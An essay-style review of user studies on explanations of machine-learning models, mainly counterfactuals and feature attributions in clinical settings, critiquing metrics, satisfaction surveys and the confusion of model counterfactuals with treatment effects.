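| What the test measures | Example question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | How satisfying is this explanation? | Whether the reader understood it |
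| Self-reported understanding | Do you understand how the network reached this prediction? | Whether the reader is right |
| Ability to predict the model | Would the network still rate her high-risk if her BMI were average? | Whether the network is right |
| Quality of the decision | Does this patient need treatment? | Whether the explanation helped, or only the prediction |

A reader can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. The attribution is short and clear, so many readers would say they understand it, but some would wrongly predict that an average BMI makes the patient low-risk. A reader who can predict the network perfectly will still make bad decisions if they follow it when it is wrong.

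Domnich and colleagues cite one study in which counterfactuals raised people's satisfaction and trust without significantly improving their predictions of the model, and another in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions without reliably raising their trust. Satisfaction can depend on how an explanation is phrased. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who read counterfactual explanations scored 27.8 on a satisfaction scale, compared with 22.8 for those who read causal ones, which scored lower than descriptions that explained nothing.

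LIME's inventors asked crowd workers which of two text classifiers would do better on new websites. One, the newsgroup classifier described earlier, scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on the websites. The other, trained without many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Anyone who went by held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier, but people who saw explanations of a few posts were good at picking the better one.

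In a second test, researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 said it might be using the snow or background. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

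This is good evidence that LIME can help technically trained people find a fault. But the test included no good classifier for comparison, so it doesn't show whether explanations help people tell good models from bad ones or just make them more suspicious. Both tests also used text or images, not tabular data.

### Do the usual metrics predict people's ratings?

Researchers could skip some user studies if metrics such as sparsity closely matched people's opinions of explanations. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues tested whether they do in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, published in March 2026. They trained boosted-tree models on three tabular datasets, covering edible and poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels, and heart disease. They generated counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method and chose 85 valid ones that varied widely on the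 metrics.

The final sample was 167 people recruited online. Each saw 12 counterfactuals, displayed next to the original case with the changes highlighted. For each one, they rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. The five ratings were correlated, so Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score.

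They compared the ratings with seven metrics. Three were the number of changed features, the size of the change and the distance to the training data. The others were:

- **Diversity:** how unrelated the changed features are to each other.
- **Oracle score:** how confidently the model and a second classifier both assign the new class.
- **Completeness:** how much of the SHAP importance of the top five features belongs to features that changed.
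- **Trust score:** the counterfactual's distance from the nearest other class, divided by its distance from its new class. Despite the name, it doesn't involve anyone's trust.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score (r = 0.31, p = 0.004). That would survive a correction for testing seven metrics, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. Part of the reason is that the tables disagreed with each other:

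| Table | Counterfactuals rated | Significant correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Negative, −0.38 to −0.64, for metrics including the number of changes, their size and their diversity |
| Obesity levels | 30 | Mostly positive, 0.37 to 0.52, for diversity, trust score and completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | None |

Liedeker and colleagues concluded that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity, but the opposite may be true. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the scale wasn't reversed, a positive correlation means that people gave worse ratings as the metric rose. This wouldn't affect the size of the correlations or the disagreement between tables, but it would affect any advice about which explanations people prefer.

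Combining metrics didn't reliably help predict ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 possible combinations with five kinds of predictive model. The best, random forests, had an average R² of −0.47, which is worse than guessing the average rating every time. In the example they describe in detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the highest R² was 0.33, using three metrics. Because this was the best of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals, it probably overstates how well those metrics would predict satisfaction with new ones.

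The study was too small to rule out modest relationships. Within one table, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but by the same calculation, it would detect a correlation of 0.3 only about a third of the time. A model with seven predictors and about 20 training examples also tends to fail even if the predictors contain some information, so the drop in performance from adding metrics is weak evidence that the metrics are useless. People's ratings of the same explanation also varied a lot, which limits how well any metric could predict the average.

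All the counterfactuals were valid and came from one method, so the metrics might do better at separating a good method from a terrible one. The raters were also lay people, and the researchers did not test their knowledge of mushrooms or medicine. Few of them can have known whether a prediction of heart disease was accurate, but they had to judge this in the first question.

Still, the result is enough to reject the common assumption that people will find a method's explanations better if it changes fewer features. On a new table, they might even find those explanations worse.

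### What makes people satisfied

Domnich and colleagues got a much more impressive-looking result by predicting satisfaction from other human ratings. They analysed answers from 206 people, of whom 196 passed the quality checks. Each person rated 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Software generated many of the scenarios from tabular datasets such as Adult and Pima, and the researchers altered some to widen the range of quality.

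A linear formula based on the seven qualities explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether a person could make the change) and trust (belief that the change would bring about the desired outcome). Each extra point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 extra points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. Without feasibility and trust, the formula still explained 58% of the variation.

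This doesn't contradict Liedeker and colleagues, because the same person supplied both the predictors and the outcome while looking at the same explanation. Someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on every quality. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports that nearly all the qualities correlated with each other and suggests that people grade an explanation as a whole. The formula needs people's ratings as input, so a developer can't use it to avoid asking them.

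In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman who worked 20 hours a week was told that she must get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Given the finding about trust, people who believe the degree would work will tend to be more satisfied with this explanation, but the model's prediction isn't evidence that it would. A team that tunes its explanations for satisfaction may therefore encourage people to believe that the suggested changes will work.

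Domnich and colleagues also found that people with machine-learning experience or a medical background had different rating patterns from other participants (p = 0.030 and p = 0.016). However, they tested six background characteristics, and neither result would remain significant after correction for multiple tests, so the differences need confirming.

### Closest counterfactuals can teach more than plausible ones

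Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, measured learning directly. They invented a game in which players feed a pack of aliens with up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. Players didn't know that in the tree's training data, growth depended on the second plant only if the meal also included one or two leaves of the fourth plant or at least four of the fifth.

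After every second round of the 12, players saw what they could have fed the aliens to get a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual to their own choice. The other saw only counterfactuals from the tree's training data, a common way to guarantee plausibility. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to learn more because it would see more representative examples.

Instead, players who saw the closest counterfactuals had larger packs by the end than those who saw the plausible ones, and in the last round the difference was a little over one standard deviation. Both groups rated the feedback about equally helpful, averaging 3.70 for the closest counterfactuals and 3.64 for the plausible ones, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed the difference in pack size.

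The more successful players had learned to get good results from the model without being able to describe it. When asked which plants mattered, they got 2.9 out of five right on average, while the other group got 3.2 and guessing would give 2.5.

A likely reason for the main result is that a small change to a player's own choice shows which part of it was wrong, whereas an example from the training data may differ in several ways at once. Kuhl and colleagues add that nobody has prior knowledge of what aliens eat, so restricting the examples to realistic ones couldn't help players the way it might help a doctor. Quality checks removed 16 players from the plausible group and 10 from the other, leaving 74 of 100 for the final analysis, so the groups were no longer strictly random. The experiment is a good reason to test whether plausibility constraints help readers, but it doesn't show that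 clinicians would learn more from examples of unrealistic patients.

### What 39 nurses and physicians preferred

In July 2026, Brown and colleagues published the comparison most relevant to hospital data. They had trained a neural network on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict whether a ward patient would die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. For the study, they took five real patients the network rated high-risk and altered some of their readings to raise the predicted risk further. A clinician on the team checked that the resulting cases were realistic.

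Of the 62 nurses and physicians who started the survey, 39 finished it. For each patient, they first ranked the five features they thought best indicated high risk. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise the ranking after each one. One explanation was a feature attribution from Integrated Gradients, not LIME. Another was a counterfactual from CoMTE, which swaps in whole series of readings from another patient. The third was a rule from Anchors, such as "if respiratory rate is above 20 and heart rate is above 92, then high risk". While those conditions hold, changes to other features are unlikely to alter the predicted class.

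After each explanation, participants rated whether it had increased their trust in the prediction and their understanding of the model, and whether they understood the explanation itself. Ratings ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). At the end, participants answered a questionnaire about each type of explanation in general. The leads in the table are adjusted for differences between participants, so they don't exactly equal the differences between the averages.

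| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule | Attribution's lead over counterfactual; over rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After each explanation** | | | | |
| Trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.17; 0.21 |
| Understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.18; 0.18 |
| Understanding of the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.23; 0.22 |
| Features re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.31; 0.24 |
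| **Closing questionnaire** | | | | |
| Trust in the prediction | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.24; 0.24 (not significant) |
| Understanding of the model | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not significant |
| Understanding of the explanation | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 | Not significant |
| Influence on thinking | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.32; 0.35 |

Attributions scored highest on every measure, but by small margins. A lead of 0.2 is equivalent to one clinician in five giving a rating one step higher on the five-point scale. In the closing questionnaire, the differences in trust and in both kinds of understanding were no longer statistically significant. For trust, the lead had grown slightly, so the loss of significance more likely came from each person giving one answer per explanation type instead of five. For understanding the explanation, the gap between attributions and rules had nearly closed.

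The study measured trust and understanding only by self-report. It didn't ask participants to predict the network's output for another patient, so it doesn't show who understood the network correctly. Greater trust is good only when the prediction is correct. The study couldn't test whether clinicians trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones, because the network had flagged all five patients and none was a known false alarm.

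Re-ranking is a behaviour, so it is stronger evidence of influence, but it doesn't show whether the new rankings were better. The task also favoured attributions, because participants had to name the five most important features and an attribution is a list of important features. Brown and colleagues displayed the top five features in each attribution, plus any others that appeared in the patient's counterfactual or rule, so participants saw five to seven features in an attribution but only three to five in a counterfactual.

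Eighteen of the 39 participants also wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number as included attributions. Most participants wanted short lists. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* found similar preferences in interviews with cardiovascular staff. The staff liked SHAP's bar charts best for routine use and found counterfactuals valuable but too slow and complex, so they suggested making them available at a click.

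Lay readers may have different preferences. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 118 non-experts to counterfactual images, LIME or another attribution method. The counterfactuals did significantly better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. A picture of the same organ without the disease may be easier to understand than coloured patches. Brown and colleagues' counterfactuals, by contrast, were several sets of curves.

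### Explanations and clinical decisions

These preferences don't show that patients would get better care. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested decisions in a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two patients without AI predictions and six with them. For three of those six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. Half the participants also saw explanations of the predictions.

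The explanations were heatmaps highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that the model relied on, so the study did not test counterfactuals or LIME on tabular data. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

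The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). Participants who saw them still did much worse than with no AI. The study gives no good reason to rely on heatmaps to counter bias, though it doesn't rule out that they help.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. A participant had to notice that the model relied on bone, work out that bone density reflects age, and conclude that the diagnosis was unsafe. The students in the wolf test had an easier task because the researchers asked them directly how the classifier worked and whether they trusted it, while Jabbour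 and colleagues asked participants for a diagnosis. An attribution for tabular data would at least have listed age by name, and it would be worth testing whether that is enough for participants to notice the bias.

Other studies have also found that the prediction matters much more than the explanation:

- The medical imaging review describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans alone, then with an AI prediction, then with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5%, 87.7% and 88.5%. The last step was not statistically significant, and it always came last, so it may partly reflect another look at the scan.
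- In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced them, but adding the importance of each feature had no greater influence. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had changed their prescriptions.

The second study measured influence and did not assess whether the doses were right. But its last finding is a serious problem for anyone who evaluates explanations by questionnaire. Doctors' attitudes to AI seem to be an equally poor guide to its influence on them. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* did not test explanations, but it reports an experiment in which most physicians gave more doses to patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug, and their opinion of AI made no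 difference.

Some studies have found that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. With explanations, they did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit, but every recommendation in that study was correct, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI would have produced the same result.

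A study of how explanations affect decisions needs to include some wrong predictions and compare the explanation with the prediction alone, not just with no AI. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* adds another useful control. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled which contribution belonged to which feature and gave clinicians the faulty explanations without telling them. If people decide equally well with shuffled explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

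### A counterfactual is not a treatment effect

A clinician's most dangerous misreading of a counterfactual is to take it as a prediction of what treatment would do. In a classic example from the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care had reduced their death rate below that of other patients.

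Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die on an ordinary ward, compared with 10% of patients without it. The hospital sends everyone with asthma to intensive care, where 6% die. Its records will show a death rate of 6% with asthma and 10% without, and a model that learns this pattern describes the records accurately. If the hospital uses the model to decide who can safely stay on the ward, the death rate among patients with asthma will rise to 20%.

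For a patient without asthma, one counterfactual is that the model would have rated her lower-risk if she had asthma. It changes only one feature, and tests of validity, plausibility and stability would not reject it, because it is true of the model, resembles many real patients and would probably survive retraining. A doctor will see that it is absurd as treatment advice. This mistake is much harder to spot when the changed feature is something that doctors do try to change, such as heart rate. A fast heartbeat can be the body's way of coping with blood loss, so a drug that slows it could lower the model's predicted risk and harm the patient.

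The two quantities are different:

change in prediction = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)

treatment effect = this patient's risk with the treatment − her risk without it

The first compares the model's outputs for two records, while the second compares two futures for one person. They match only under demanding conditions. The treatment must produce exactly the changes in the counterfactual and affect the outcome in no other way. The model must predict risk accurately for the changed record. And patients who already have the changed values must not differ from this one in any unrecorded way that affects risk, as patients in intensive care differed from those on the ward. Attributions have the same limitation. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that SHAP and LIME explanations approximate the model and do not describe causal mechanisms.

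Good scores can be mistaken for evidence that explanations are clinically useful. In *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways*, Mamun, Arefeen and colleagues (2025) predicted high blood sugar after lunch from glucose monitors, activity sensors and food logs. They used DiCE to generate counterfactuals suggesting how to avoid it. In one example, either eating 5 g of fibre instead of 1 g or stepping for 39 minutes instead of nine changed the prediction to normal. All the counterfactuals were valid, and they changed two features on average. From these and two other scores, they concluded that the explanations were "clinically meaningful and actionable".

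Perfect validity means that all of DiCE's suggested changes flipped the model's prediction, but they may not have the same effect on a real person. The model was right 79% of the time, on data from ten people. For people whose data it hadn't trained on, its accuracy was 60% to 69%, depending on the version. Mamun and colleagues also point out that fibre slows the absorption of glucose and that exercise lowers blood sugar. This is evidence that the suggestions go in the right direction, but not that 4 g of fibre would be enough for this person. The researchers acknowledge that the suggestions still need clinical trials.

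*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is a more careful example. Five clinicians gave its SHAP explanations average scores between 3.6 and 4.6 on seven questions, and the paper states that these scores should not be taken as evidence of clinical benefit.

Careful wording can make readers less likely to mistake an explanation of the model for a claim about treatment. "The model would have given a lower risk for a record with a heart rate of 80" is safer than "lowering the heart rate to 80 would reduce the risk". A user study can also check for this mistake by asking whether, according to the explanation, a drug that slowed this patient's heart would make her safer. The correct answer is that the explanation gives no information about that. I would be wary of any explanation that scores highly on satisfaction while most readers answer yes,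 especially since belief in the outcome was one of the two best predictors of satisfaction in Domnich and colleagues' data.

### Asking experts to find the fake

Expert judgement is most useful when the question has a right answer. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, generated counterfactual photographs of the retina, for example by adding signs of diabetic eye disease to a healthy eye. To test whether the images were realistic, they showed experts three images at a time, two real and one counterfactual, all from the same class. The experts could view the images for up to 20 seconds and had to pick the artificial one, which they would get right a third of the time by guessing.

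Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers made 40 such choices for each of two methods. The new method uses a diffusion model to make images realistic, and participants identified its counterfactuals 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%). For an older method without a generative model, the ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time and the AI researchers 80.6%.

These percentages include correct guesses. If experts recognise a share *s* of the fakes and guess the rest, they will be right *s* + (1 − *s*)/3 of the time. By this formula, a score of 36.3% means that experts recognised about 4% of the new method's images, and the top of the confidence interval gives about 12%. For the older method, the ophthalmologists' score gives 86%. The new method did less well on another kind of retinal scan, where experts identified the fakes more often than they would have by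 guessing.

Realistic images could still show the wrong disease, so Ilanchezian and colleagues ran a second test. Five ophthalmologists decided whether eyes had diabetic disease that needed a referral. They were right 81% of the time on 20 real images, and on 20 counterfactuals they chose the intended class 78% of the time. This is encouraging, but it applies to the method's most convincing images, because the researchers had picked counterfactuals that more than five people mistook for real images in the first test.

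Both tests check plausibility without relying on a distance formula or a satisfaction scale, but neither shows that a counterfactual explains the classifier well. Some of the researchers took part themselves, which other teams should avoid.

The same test would work for tabular data. A clinician would see three patient records with the same predicted class, two from real patients and one a counterfactual, and pick the one she thought the software had made up. If she also explained her choice, her reasons would reveal problems that the usual metrics miss, such as a diastolic pressure that doesn't fit the systolic one. About 400 choices, as in the retinal study, would be enough to estimate the success rate to within five percentage points. The records need identical formatting, because she could spot a glucose of 117.3482 among whole numbers without any medical knowledge.
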